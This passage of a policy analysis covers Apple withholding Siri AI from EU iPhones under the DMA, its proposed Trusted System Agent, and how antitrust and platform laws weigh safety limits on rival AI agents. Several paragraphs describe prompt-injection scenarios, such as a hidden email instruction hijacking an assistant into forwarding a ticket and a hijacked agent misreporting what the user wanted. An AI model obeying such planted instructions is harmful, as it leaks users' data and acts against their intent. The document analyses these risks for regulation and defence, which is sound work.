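The Android case was still pending in early December 2026. Under EU law, a challenge doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders it, so by default Google must keep to the timetable in the meantime. Its draft eligibility terms are due on 1 February 2027, probably long before a judgment. They will be the first public indication of how hard Google intends to make it for rivals to qualify.

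## Why did Apple keep its new Siri off European iPhones?

Siri AI, the rebuilt Siri that Apple unveiled in June 2026, can find information across a user's apps and act in them. Under Article 6(7), Apple can't give Siri AI these abilities on iPhones in the EU without offering rivals the same features, so it withheld the assistant there. Google has the same duty for Android and must open it to rival assistants by August 2027, but Gemini keeps working on European phones in the meantime.

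### Two accounts of the same refusal

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI would not come to the EU with iOS 27 or iPadOS 27. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Europeans also wouldn't get it on the Apple Watch, where it requires a paired iPhone running Siri AI. Developers in the EU couldn't test their iPhone apps with it. But European users would get Siri AI on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset.

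Apple blamed what it called the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA. It said they wanted any AI system to have "nearly unlimited access to a user's device" as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had instead proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would pass rival assistants' requests to the system. It wanted to launch Siri AI and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

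The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. Regnier said Apple had asked for an exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied with the law. According to a transcript in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, he said the exemption would have lasted "at least 18 months" and that, during that time, no other agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

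The Commission repeated its account in *EU Citizens Q&A*, its online guide to the DMA. Apple and the Commission agree on more than their tone suggests.

| Point | Apple's account | The Commission's account | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who kept Siri AI out | Regulators, by refusing every proposal | Apple alone | Apple announced the decision. The DMA allows new products but requires equal access |
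| What Apple offered | A design for safe access, the Trusted System Agent | No concrete proposal that would comply | Apple outlined such a design publicly in May |
| What the 18 months were for | Introducing rivals' access gradually | An exemption from the law | Both accounts have Siri AI launching before rivals have full access |
| What rivals must get | Nearly unlimited access | Features equivalent to Siri's, if the user consents | Article 6(7) requires the same features, subject to the integrity exception |

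Neither side's statement includes the proposals, so outsiders can't check how detailed they were. The Commission's wording doesn't rule out that Apple presented a design that officials thought fell short of the law.

The Commission is right that the DMA doesn't forbid Siri AI. But the law required Apple to give rivals access from the first day, which Apple was unwilling or unable to do. Launching first and arranging access later would have risked a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

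Regnier said the Commission "won't give any exemptions", just as a police officer wouldn't excuse a driver from the speed limit. But the Commission has been more flexible with Google. Its Android decision gives Google more than a year to open features that Gemini already uses. Google received that time through a formal decision with deadlines and reporting duties, whereas Apple wanted a head start for a product it hadn't yet released. Even so, the Commission can evidently tolerate a period in which a gatekeeper's assistant has better access than its rivals.

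### From quarrel to talks

At the end of June, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, on a call. A Commission spokesperson described it as constructive, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. Apple released its new systems on 14 September, but iPhones in the EU kept the old Siri.

Apple's tone softened a month later. In the small print of its 13 October product announcements, the company wrote that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). It also wrote there that it would not sell HomeView, its new tablet with a speaker, in the EU.

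The most hopeful report is second-hand. According to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), the journalist Malte Kirchner heard at an Apple event in late October that the outlook was better than the footnote implied. mobiFlip guesses that Siri AI will reach the EU with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027. By early December 2026, Apple had not confirmed a date, and neither side had announced an agreement.

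### How the Trusted System Agent would work

Apple described an intermediary of this kind, which it called a "trusted OS agent", in its 13 May response to the draft measures for Android. heise online's *Dispute over EU AI orders* notes that Apple had not presented such a security model in public before. The Trusted System Agent that Apple named in June fits the description in that response.

A rival assistant would send its request to an agent inside the operating system, and the two would communicate in natural language. The system's agent would decide whether to carry out the request, would limit the data it returned and would ask the user to confirm "where appropriate". Apple says rivals would get equivalent ways of being summoned and an equivalent place in the user interface. They would not get raw access to personal data or other apps.

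Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on an iPhone, "Text my sister what time my train gets in", and the ticket is in their email. Apple has published only an outline, but the request would probably go like this:

1. The user summons ChatGPT as easily as Siri.
2. ChatGPT asks the system's agent to find the arrival time and text it to the user's sister.
3. The system's agent checks that the request matches what the user wants, then searches the email itself.
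4. It prepares the message, asks the user to confirm it if necessary, and sends it.
5. It reports back to ChatGPT, which may learn the arrival time but never sees the inbox.

With direct access, ChatGPT would do more of the work:

1. The user summons ChatGPT, having already allowed it to search email, look up contacts and send messages.
2. iOS returns the emails that match ChatGPT's search, and the app may send them to OpenAI's servers.
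3. ChatGPT's model finds the arrival time and writes the message.
4. ChatGPT calls the "send message" action. iOS can still check the permission and ask the user to confirm, as it does with Siri's actions.

Direct access can therefore include safeguards. The main difference is which company's model reads the private data and decides what to do with it.

| | Trusted System Agent | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
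| Data collection by the rival | The system limits what the company receives | The company receives whatever the permission covers |
| Hidden instructions | Apple's agent has to resist them | Each rival's model has to resist them, but iOS can still hold back an action |
| Speed | At least one extra step for a second agent | No second agent |
| Capability | Depends on what Apple's agent can find and do | Depends on the rival's model and the features iOS opens |
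| What Apple could learn | What rivals' users ask for, perhaps in their own words | Which system features a rival uses, and when |

The intermediary is most useful against a company that abuses its access. OpenAI couldn't keep an inbox it had never received.

The intermediary's effect on hijacking is less certain. Another email in the inbox might contain a hidden instruction to forward the ticket to a stranger, and ChatGPT's model might follow it if it had direct access. With the intermediary, Apple's agent would read the email instead, but an attacker could try to hijack that agent too if it also runs on a language model. Apple could concentrate its defences on one agent, which would benefit every assistant, but a successful attack on that agent could then work through every assistant on the phone. Apple's outline includes no test results to help settle which effect is larger.

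The system's agent would also need to know what the user said. If a hijacked ChatGPT falsely reported that the user wanted the ticket forwarded, the agent could detect the error only by comparing the request with the user's own words. Apple says the system must keep actions within "actual expressed user intent", which would be hard to do from a rival's summary. A better safety check would therefore show Apple more of what people say to its competitors' assistants.

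That information would be commercially valuable because Apple could see which tasks people prefer to give to ChatGPT. The Commission's guide says gatekeepers may not use data that a business generates on their platforms to outcompete that business. But a rival would struggle to prove that Apple had broken this rule. The risk would be smaller if the agent ran entirely on the phone and kept no records of requests, but Apple doesn't promise either in its outline.

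Rivals would also lose some control over quality. If Apple's agent missed the email with the ticket, ChatGPT couldn't search the inbox itself, even if its model was better at finding things. Tasks that need several rounds of searching would be affected most, because each round could involve both agents. Siri's limits might also apply to rivals. Its templates for acting in apps don't cover shopping, so if the intermediary relied on them, no rival could complete a grocery order through it.

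Apple argues that rivals could compete on "the quality of their AI, integrations, domain expertise and user experience". This may be true for small developers, who could request an action in plain language without building software that operates other apps. But under this design, a company whose main strength is its model would lose some of the work the model does best, such as deciding which of a thousand emails matters.

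### How strong is Apple's safety argument?

Apple first argues that AI models are unpredictable. In its response, it cites security researchers' finding in January 2026 that a single click could make Microsoft's Copilot leak a user's personal data. It also cites a March case in which excessive default permissions in Google's Vertex AI platform let researchers turn a compromised model against the system that hosted it.

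These examples support firm limits on agents, but not looser limits for the platform owner's agent. The flaws were in products from Microsoft and Google, two of the most experienced software companies. Apple's new models are built on Google's Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in tests by Chen and colleagues, although Siri AI uses different models with Apple's own safeguards.

Apple's second argument is that consent offers weak protection, and the studies of how people answer permission requests support it well. Apple compares relying on consent to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes. It also objected to the draft telling Google to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts", because people might need reminders of how much access they had granted. But the weakness of consent is a reason to add other safeguards for every assistant, including Siri AI.

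Apple's third argument is against rules that treat all developers alike. The April draft required independent third parties to do any vetting and to apply it "equally to all developers–including Alphabet". Apple calls this a false equivalence, saying a platform owner shouldn't have to trust an unknown developer as much as a part of its own system that it audits continuously. It also objects to taking vetting away from the platform owner, and asks who would be accountable if an outside body approved an app that then harmed people.

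Apple is right that an unknown developer deserves closer scrutiny than a well-tested system component. But the same rules can apply to both without assuming that both are equally trustworthy. A common test could require every agent to withstand the same attacks, and Siri AI should pass easily if Apple's engineering is as good as the company says. The comparison with a referee also leaves out that Apple has its own competing agent. Accountability is a harder question, because a certifier that approves a dangerous agent has to answer for it in some way.

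Some of these objections may also be out of date. Apple's June account of what regulators would demand for iOS was a response to the April draft. The Commission has since let Google require certification for the restricted features, so regulators may now accept different terms for iOS.

Safety also doesn't explain why Apple planned to launch Siri AI first. If rivals' access would be dangerous until the intermediary is ready, that is a reason to delay their access, but Apple could delay Siri AI too and release it with the completed intermediary. Its engineers would have as much time as they needed, and Siri would get no head start. Counted from the September release of iOS 27, the 18-month plan would have left some of the rivals' access unfinished until as late as March 2028.

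### Would Siri AI have to use the same intermediary?

Apple describes the Trusted System Agent as a way for rivals to access "the same features and capabilities as Siri AI", but this description leaves open whether Siri would also access them through the Trusted System Agent.

Siri already faces some of the same checks when it acts, including confirmation prompts from iOS, but access to data is a separate issue. According to Pixel Envy, Nicolas Lellouche of Numerama spoke to the Apple executive Greg Joswiak and reported that Siri AI builds a searchable index of all the user's communications and data. Apple suggested that advertisers would use AI to extract this data if Europe forced Apple to open access. The fear is reasonable, because anyone with access to the index could search the user's whole digital life. But the index also makes Siri AI useful, so an assistant that can only ask another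 agent to search it will be at a disadvantage.

Apple could avoid most of this conflict by treating the system's agent as part of iOS and making Siri AI send its requests through that agent, under the same limits as ChatGPT. Siri and its rivals would then compete on equal terms, and no assistant would receive the raw index. Apple would have to separate the product that talks to the user from the software that handles the data, which could make Siri slower or less capable.

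Apple's reading of Article 6(7) would let it avoid that separation. In its May response, Apple argues that software can be either a feature of the operating system or a service that competes with rivals, but not both. Under this reading, rivals may use a feature but have no right to the other system components it uses. Apple made this point about Google's on-device models. Applied to iOS, the argument would let Apple open the intermediary to rivals while keeping the components it uses closed.

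The Commission's Android measures go further, since they let rivals both use Gemini Nano and run their own models. A similar approach to iOS would probably let rivals use Apple's agent, while still requiring some direct access for those that preferred to build their own. A critic quoted by The Verge Today (2026) compares Apple's security model to a Jenga tower that "risks collapsing when interoperability is introduced", because it depends on one company controlling every layer. If the critic is right, opening iOS safely is difficult partly because of how Apple chose to build it.

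### Why does the Mac get Siri AI?

The Commission has designated iOS, iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser as Apple's gatekeeper services. It hasn't designated macOS, so Article 6(7) doesn't apply to it, and Apple can offer Siri AI to Mac users in the EU without opening the same features to rivals.

The Mac is also more open than the iPhone. Users can install programs from the web and allow them to record the screen, read most files and control other programs. So on a Mac in the EU, Siri AI can run alongside another company's agent that has much of the access Apple considers too dangerous on an iPhone. The user's permission is one of the main safeguards.

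This weakens any claim that Siri AI can't safely share a device with powerful rivals. It also counts against mobiFlip's suspicion that Siri AI wasn't finished, which the site supports by noting that many languages were missing from the test version. Apple did have trouble delivering its assistant on time, and in May it agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US lawsuit over the delay, according to MacRumors. But an unfinished product or a missing German version would affect Macs as well as iPhones.

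The comparison with the Mac doesn't prove that the same access would be equally safe on a phone. People use their phones to approve bank payments and carry the phone's microphone and location sensor with them all day. Many more people would also be exposed. Apple's May response said only that it was "not prepared to make those trade-offs for iOS", which is consistent with having made different ones for the Mac. Even with permission to read files, a Mac program doesn't receive the index that Apple has built for Siri.

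Apple controls the Vision Pro's software much more tightly than the Mac's, yet Siri AI is available on both in the EU. The Commission has designated neither device's operating system under the DMA. Siri AI is missing from the two systems that the Commission has designated, and from the watch, which depends on an iPhone. This pattern confirms Apple's statement that the DMA is the reason for the delay, but it doesn't show whether Apple is mainly protecting its users from rivals or protecting Siri from competition, since either motive would produce the same list of devices.

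### Is withholding features a rational response?

Some critics of the DMA regard withholding a feature as the rational response to a rule that makes a company give rivals whatever access it gives its own products. Apple set out the legal reasoning behind this view in its May response, arguing that Article 6(7) "has no disparity to remedy" where a gatekeeper offers no competing service. On that reading, Apple has nothing new to share as long as Siri AI stays off European iPhones, although it must still open the features that the old Siri uses.

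Launching Siri AI in Europe would please customers and help sell iPhones, but Apple would also have to pay for the engineering that rivals need, accept some risk from their agents and give up the advantage of having the only assistant with deep access. The more a feature's value depends on exclusive access, the stronger Apple's reason to hold it back. Apple also complains that companies such as Samsung, Meta and OpenAI can expand in AI without comparable obligations, and warns that the Commission's approach will "inevitably deter investments in the EU".

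Apple does have this incentive, and it has acted in a similar way before. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) described the June announcement as a repeat of an earlier delay, this time without a timeline. But withholding Siri AI can be rational for Apple even if the rule is not a mistake. Without Siri AI, European iPhone users have a less capable phone and rival assistants gain no new access, but no assistant gets the kind of early lead that Scott Morton fears would tip the market. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and whether it ends with better access for rivals.

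Withholding a product can also be a bargaining tactic. Apple used part of its June developer conference to explain the delay, and the more European users blame the Commission for it, the more pressure the Commission will face to compromise. mobiFlip argues that Apple could have launched Siri AI without some of its extras. Apple held back even the writing tools and the app for revisiting past conversations, which seem to need less access to other apps than ordering a taxi or sending a message does. Those tools may be hard to separate from the rest of Siri AI, but a partial launch would also have weakened Apple's argument that the DMA was keeping the whole product from Europeans.

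Withholding the new Siri will become riskier for Apple if Google keeps to its timetable. From August 2027, Europeans with Android phones should be able to choose among several assistants that can act across their apps. If iPhone owners still had only the old Siri by then, Apple would be relying on their reluctance to switch phones.

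## What do antitrust cases and other countries' platform laws add?

The DMA applies only in the EU and only to services that the Commission has designated. Antitrust law covers any company with enough market power, whether or not a regulator has designated it, and also applies to contracts about which assistant comes preinstalled on a phone. Britain and Japan have their own platform laws. All of these regimes let a company defend a restriction on safety grounds, but they differ in what the company has to prove. Few cases so far involve AI agents, so most of what follows depends on how far courts would extend rulings about car screens, app stores and search engines.

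### The charging app that Google kept off car screens

The closest European precedent concerns JuicePass, an app that the Italian energy company Enel launched in 2018 so that drivers of electric cars could find and reserve charging points. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Developers adapt their apps to Android Auto with templates from Google, and Google had none for charging apps. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position* (2025), Google first said that only media and messaging apps were compatible. It later cited security and the need to ration the resources that a new template would take. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice how to apply EU law.

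Google's best argument came from *Bronner*, a 1998 case about a newspaper that wanted to use a bigger competitor's delivery network. Under *Bronner*, a dominant company must share something it built for its own business only if a rival can't do without it. Enel could manage without Android Auto because drivers could still use its JuicePass app on their phones.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 25 February 2025 that this condition doesn't protect a platform built for other companies to use. In its summary of the judgment, the Court explains that forcing an owner to share a private network interferes with its property and may discourage investment. Both concerns are weaker when the owner has already invited other companies in. So Enel only had to show that Android Auto would make its app more attractive and that the refusal could hinder competition. It didn't matter that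 Enel and its competitors had kept growing in the meantime.

The same reasoning would help a company with a rival AI agent. Apple and Google could point out that anyone can offer an assistant as an ordinary app, and under *Bronner* that might have ended the case. After the Android Auto ruling, pointing to a weaker alternative like this isn't a complete defense.

The Court also held that if no suitable template exists, the platform owner may refuse to create one if doing so would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise the owner has to build the template within a reasonable time. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025), technical difficulty, limited resources and regulatory constraints can justify a delay but not a refusal. The platform owner has to prove its grounds for refusing or delaying.

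This standard is more generous to the platform owner than the DMA. The owner can charge a fair fee that reflects the cost of the work and gives the owner an appropriate benefit, whereas Article 6(7) requires free access. The owner can also ask for time, so Apple's plan to introduce the Trusted System Agent over 18 months looks better under this standard than it did to the officials who apply the DMA. But a court would weigh Apple's engineering difficulties against rivals' needs, and rivals need access most while Siri AI is gaining its first users.

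It is less clear whether the ruling covers the features most useful to agents. Google could argue that it built Computer Control for its own services, so a rival would have to meet the stricter *Bronner* test. A rival would reply that the platform is Android as a whole, which Google built for other companies' apps. Clifford Chance notes that older and stricter case law still applies to technical information about platforms that their owners never meant to share. The outcome may therefore depend on whether a court considers the whole operating system or only the individual feature.

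Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, applied the ruling in October 2025. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM’s Decision* reports that the court treated Android Auto as an extension of Android and found no real justification for Google's refusal, even allowing for the time the work required. Enel's JuicePass had been missing from car screens for all of 2020 and the first months of 2021, while sales of electric cars were growing strongly. The court upheld the finding of abuse but told the competition authority to recalculate the fine, counting only the period until Google issued the final template in April 2021, more than four years before the court's decision.

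### The Android fine and the burden of proof

The Android case, in which Google was fined €4.1 billion, is relevant for its reasoning about defaults and the burden of proof. The European Commission objected to several kinds of contract. One required phone makers to preinstall Google Search and Chrome to get the Play Store. Another, the anti-fragmentation agreements, barred makers who wanted Google's apps from selling any device with a version of Android that Google hadn't approved.

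Google defended the anti-fragmentation agreements as protection for Android's integrity and quality, arguing that incompatible versions could damage the whole system. The EU's General Court, the lower of the two courts, rejected this defense in 2022. It pointed to Android's rapid growth as evidence that fragmentation had not threatened its survival. It also found that Google's justification didn't address the abuse, which concerned only devices without Google's apps. Google said that reserving the name "Android" for compatible devices wouldn't have been enough, but gave no detailed evidence.

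The higher court dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026. Its judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission* (2026), confirms that a dominant company has to justify conduct that would otherwise be abusive. There are two ways to do so:

- **Necessity:** the company shows that the conduct was objectively necessary.
- **Efficiency:** the company shows that the conduct produced gains that offset the harm to competition and consumers, that it was necessary for those gains, and that it left effective competition in place.

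Google would struggle to justify reserving screen automation for Gemini on the second route. Even if the rule reduced hijacking, it would stop every rival from operating apps that way. Google would need to argue that structured actions, or some other way of operating apps, left enough competition, which is difficult while it reserves structured actions too.

The judgment is limited authority on safety because the Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law. It dismissed Google's complaints about the integrity defence as inadmissible because ruling on them would have meant reassessing facts, so it did not examine whether fragmentation was dangerous. A gatekeeper with better evidence than Google had could still succeed with that defence.

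The Court's treatment of preinstallation may matter more for assistants. It accepted that people tend to keep the apps that come with a phone, which it calls status quo bias. The press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), adds that Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its services alone explained their behaviour. The Commission's 2026 measures for AI on Android still let phone makers sell the position of preinstalled assistant. If Google made phone makers preinstall Gemini to get the Play Store, as it once did with Search, regulators could base a case on the 2026 judgment.

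Google also argued, unsuccessfully, that the Commission had to prove Google's contracts could shut out a competitor as efficient as Google itself. The Court held that this test makes little sense where network effects and barriers to entry may stop such a competitor from ever appearing. The ruling helps small AI companies, whose agents may be worse than Gemini partly because they lack Gemini's access. PPC Land's *Google loses efficiency test defense* cautions that it is still unclear how well the reasoning applies to newer disputes about AI.

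PPC Land traces the case to a March 2013 complaint, more than 13 years before the final judgment. Scott Morton prefers the DMA for AI assistants because of delays like this.

### The Justice Department's case against Apple

No US law requires Apple or Google to open their phones in advance, so the government has to sue, usually under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple under Section 2 in March 2024. On 30 June 2025, a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case, according to Mintz's *Judge Allows Justice Department’s iPhone Monopolization Suit to Proceed* (2025).

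Reuters lists the lawsuit's main examples as super apps, cloud gaming, messaging, smartwatches and digital wallets. Agents are not among them, but super apps are the most similar. A super app combines many small programs, such as a taxi service and a shop. The government says super apps would make it easier to leave the iPhone because people could find the same services on any phone. An agent that orders groceries, books taxis and sends messages could have the same effect.

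Apple says that many of the restrictions the government attacks are privacy and security features, a position that Daring Fireball's *Apple Gives Legal Middle Finger to DOJ Challenge* (2026) notes with some sympathy. The government replies that Apple protects users selectively. Its complaint calls Apple's security arguments an "elastic shield" that stretches or shrinks with Apple's financial interests. When the Justice Department filed the case, its antitrust chief, Jonathan Kanter, said that Apple's conduct had made its system "less private and less secure" (Fortune, 2024). One of the complaint's examples was that texts between iPhones and Android phones were unencrypted.

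US courts usually handle such a dispute in steps. The government first has to show that the conduct harms competition. If Apple then offers a legitimate reason for it, such as security, the government has to show that the reason is a pretext, that a less restrictive measure would have worked, or that the harm outweighs the benefit. In Europe, by contrast, a dominant company has to prove that its restriction is necessary.

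In July 2026, a specially appointed judge gave Apple access to documents from 14 federal agencies, including the CIA and the Department of Defense, for its defense in the Justice Department's antitrust case. Apple wants to know how the agencies evaluate, buy and use smartphones, according to *Apple wins discovery fight over federal agency documents in DOJ case* (Mendes, 2026). The Justice Department has challenged the order. If the documents show that agencies choose iPhones because they are secure, they will support Apple's claim that buyers value security. They are less likely to show that each restriction is needed, since an agency might value the iPhone's encryption and have no view on whether a rival assistant should be able to send a text.

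Apple also told the court in 2024 that limiting apps' access was "one and the same" as deciding whom to do business with, Law360 reports. US law gives even monopolists broad freedom to choose their business partners, so this argument could protect Apple's refusal to share Siri's features even if sharing them would be safe. The judge let the lawsuit continue, but Apple can raise the argument again. The argument contrasts with the Android Auto ruling, under which a company that has opened its platform has a stronger duty to share it.

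The case was still in its evidence stage in October 2026. The two sides had been in early settlement talks that summer. *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple had made several offers and that the Trump administration's antitrust chief wanted to resolve inherited cases quickly. Reuters could not establish whether the states had joined the talks. In September, the governments opposed Apple's request for more time, calling continued delay an "acute concern" because they seek only a court order to stop the conduct (MLex, *Delays in Apple monopolization suit an 'acute concern,' US DOJ, states say*, 2026).

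A disagreement over newer documents could determine how much the case concerns AI. AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026) reports that the Justice Department feared important evidence had emerged over the previous year, after document collection had ended. During that year, Apple prepared Siri AI and had a dispute with the makers of coding apps. Without documents from that period, the court would judge Apple mainly on how it treated smartwatches and digital wallets.

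### What Epic's cases said about security

Epic Games sued both companies over their app stores. It lost its main antitrust claims against Apple, and security was a large part of the reason. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, accepted that Apple's wish to protect users was a legitimate justification and not a pretext. It also accepted that a closed, carefully policed iPhone gives buyers a real alternative to the more open Android.

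Epic then had to prove that something less restrictive would work almost as well. It proposed the system Apple uses on the Mac, which scans programs from outside the store for malware without a person reviewing each one. The courts found that Epic had not shown how this would match the iPhone's protection without large costs to Apple. The ruling helps a platform owner that wants to keep rivals' agents out, because a challenger who proposes certifying those agents instead has to present a detailed scheme and evidence that it would stop hijacking.

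The part of the case that Epic won shows how a platform can use a safety warning to deter customers from paying elsewhere. A trial judge had ordered Apple to let apps tell customers about cheaper ways to pay on the web. Apple responded with a full-screen warning and a commission of up to 27% on those purchases. In April 2025, the judge found Apple in contempt, citing internal messages in which staff looked for wording that would sound frightening, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding that December. Apple and Google will also write many of the permission prompts that users see before a rival's agent can read the screen. A frank warning about data access is reasonable, but this ruling suggests that a court would compare it with what users see when they turn on Siri or Gemini, and would examine internal emails about how it was drafted.

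Google did worse. A jury found in December 2023 that it had monopolised the distribution of Android apps, and the trial judge, James Donato, ordered it to open Android to rival stores. Google said the changes would harm users' privacy and security. Geo News' *Google loses legal fight over Android app monopoly in Epic Games case* reports that Epic disputed this at trial and on appeal, with support from Microsoft and two US government agencies. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2025.

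Judge Donato's order let Google take reasonable measures to keep rival stores and their apps secure, as long as these were comparable to its measures for its own store. In a dispute, Google had to prove that its requirements were strictly necessary and narrowly tailored, which is close to the wording of the DMA's integrity exception. Google had this burden because a jury had already found against it. In the Apple case, Epic had to disprove Apple's justification because no court had found Apple to be an unlawful monopolist in that market.

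Epic and Google later agreed to settle, so the order is more useful as a model than as a lasting rule. It suggests that if a US court opened phones to rival agents, it would probably allow security checks, require the platform owner's own agent to pass them, and make the owner justify any check that a rival challenged.

### Deals over which assistant comes with the phone

Two other US cases concern contracts rather than technical access. In the first, a court found that Google had kept an illegal monopoly in search by paying phone makers, Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on the remedies in September 2025 and extended them to AI, because he expected chatbots to compete with search engines and did not want Google to repeat its strategy with them. Google may no longer make exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app or require phone makers to include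 Gemini in order to get the Play Store. It can still pay for placement. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

In *Would Exclusive Agreements to Integrate Google’s Gemini into iPhones Conflict with Recent Antitrust Rulings?*, Kershen considers the ruling's restrictions on exclusive agreements alongside early reports that Gemini would do some of Siri's planning and summarising under Apple's brand. A preinstalled Gemini app is clearly within the ruling's purpose, but a Google model that works unseen behind Siri is a harder case, because users never choose it and may not know it is there. The remedy would still matter if Apple's contract with Google kept it from using other companies' models.

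None of this gives a rival agent the right to read a screen or press a button in another app. A phone maker could now preinstall ChatGPT beside Gemini without losing the Play Store, but ChatGPT would still need Android's permission to do what Gemini does. The remedies do contain a useful idea about safety, which is that the government, advised by a technical committee, approves the security standards rivals must meet to get some of Google's search data. Google therefore doesn't set the entry conditions for its own competitors, whereas it may do so for AI assistants in the EU.

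The second case is the only one that has been about an AI assistant from the start. Elon Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over their agreement to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. They say the agreement gives ChatGPT an exclusive place on the iPhone and a flow of user requests that rival chatbots, including Grok, need in order to improve. They also accuse Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store. MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025) reports that Judge Mark Pittman put the case on a four-week trial schedule beginning on 19 October 2026.

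Apple's partnership with Google complicates the exclusivity claim, since ChatGPT is no longer the only outside AI in the iPhone, but Apple still faces the complaint that it chooses which AI companies get a place there. Apple could defend that choice on safety grounds, because inspecting one partner is easier than inspecting every company that asks. It could also cite the misuse of Grok in early 2026 to help explain why Grok was not the partner. The safety argument would be weaker for excluding a careful competitor such as Anthropic, and it would not explain a promise to OpenAI that no other company could have the same position.

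### Britain's commitments

In October 2025, the UK's CMA designated Apple and Google for five years, covering their operating systems, app stores and browsers. It can now impose "conduct requirements", including requirements to make a platform work with other companies' products. Each requirement must be proportionate and needs its own consultation, so the CMA has to weigh security before imposing one. The European Parliament and member states set the equivalent duty in the EU's DMA itself, so the argument about security comes afterwards.

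A company that breaks a conduct requirement has a defence if it satisfies the CMA that its conduct benefits users, that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and could not be achieved otherwise, and that the conduct is proportionate and doesn't eliminate effective competition. Better protection from hijacked agents could count as a benefit. British law doesn't limit the defence to a fixed list of reasons, so Apple could cite privacy, fraud prevention or battery life without having to show that they count as "integrity".

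The CMA started with commitments from Apple and Google rather than formal requirements. In the commitments, published in February 2026, both companies promised to review and rank apps fairly, objectively and transparently, without favouring their own, and to protect the data they collect from developers during review. Apple also promised a process for developers to request access to iOS features. The CMA said it would monitor the results and could impose formal requirements if the commitments failed.

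Under these commitments, the maker of a grocery agent could ask Apple to let its agent call other apps' functions, and Apple would have to consider the request objectively. Apple could still refuse on security grounds, and the developer's main remedy would be to persuade the CMA to act. The commitment on data matters to AI companies because a developer who explains to Apple's reviewers how its agent works is describing an unreleased product to the maker of Siri.

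### Japan's list of reasons

Japan's smartphone act took full effect on 18 December 2025. It applies to operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines that the Japan Fair Trade Commission has designated, all of which belong to Apple or Google. Like the DMA, it sets duties in advance. Under one of them, the owner of an operating system may not stop other companies from using the system's functions with the same performance as the owner's own products.

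The act is more explicit than the DMA about acceptable reasons for a restriction. A company may limit access when this is necessary for cybersecurity or to protect users' data or young people, and the cabinet can add other purposes by order. The restriction is allowed only if the company couldn't easily achieve the same purpose with a less restrictive measure.

| Reason for restricting an agent | DMA integrity exception | Japan's smartphone act |
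|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent could damage or take control of the system | Covered | Covered, as cybersecurity |
| The agent's developer could misuse private messages | Disputed; the Commission told Apple in 2025 that lawmakers had chosen integrity alone | Covered, as protection of users' data |
| The agent could show harmful material to a child | Hard to fit under "integrity" | Covered, as protection of young people |
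| The agent would take customers from Siri or Gemini | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row matters most for agents because a phone can't control data that has already left it. Apple could raise this risk openly in Japan, whereas the Commission treated privacy differently in its Apple and Android decisions.

A longer list of reasons doesn't make every restriction lawful, because Apple would still have to explain why certification, narrower permissions or an extra confirmation would not protect Japanese users well enough. So far, the visible change for assistants is the iPhone's side-button option. The act's effect on agents will depend mainly on whether the "functions" that must be available with equal performance include the index and app actions that Siri AI uses.

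### Can one rule work everywhere?

| Regime | What triggers it | Duty to give access | Safety grounds | Who has to prove what | Use for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DMA | Designation | The same features as the gatekeeper's own services, free | Integrity of the system and its features | Gatekeeper justifies each measure | Detailed measures for Android; iOS in dispute |
| EU: antitrust | Dominance and an abuse | Case by case; a fair fee is possible | Security, integrity, technical impossibility; wider efficiencies | Authority proves the abuse; company proves the justification | No ruling yet; Android Auto is the nearest |
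| US: antitrust | Monopoly power and harmful conduct | None in general; a court can order it | Any legitimate reason that isn't a pretext | Company offers a reason; the other side has to defeat it | Limits on exclusive Gemini deals; xAI's suit over ChatGPT |
| UK | Designation, then a specific requirement | None until the CMA imposes it; Apple has promised to consider requests | No closed list | CMA justifies the requirement; company proves the benefits of a breach | Indirect, through app review and requests for iOS features |
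| Japan | Designation | Equal performance for operating-system functions | Cybersecurity, users' data, young people, and purposes the cabinet adds | Company has to justify the restriction | A side button for rival voice assistants |

Google now lets only a preinstalled assistant use screen automation, and whether it can keep that rule depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, Google must drop the rule by August 2027. In Japan, it would need to link the rule to a listed purpose and explain why a security test wouldn't be enough. In Britain, the rule is lawful until the CMA decides otherwise. In the US, Google could keep it until somebody proved in court that Google had monopoly power, that the rule harmed competition and that Google's security reasons did not justify the rule.

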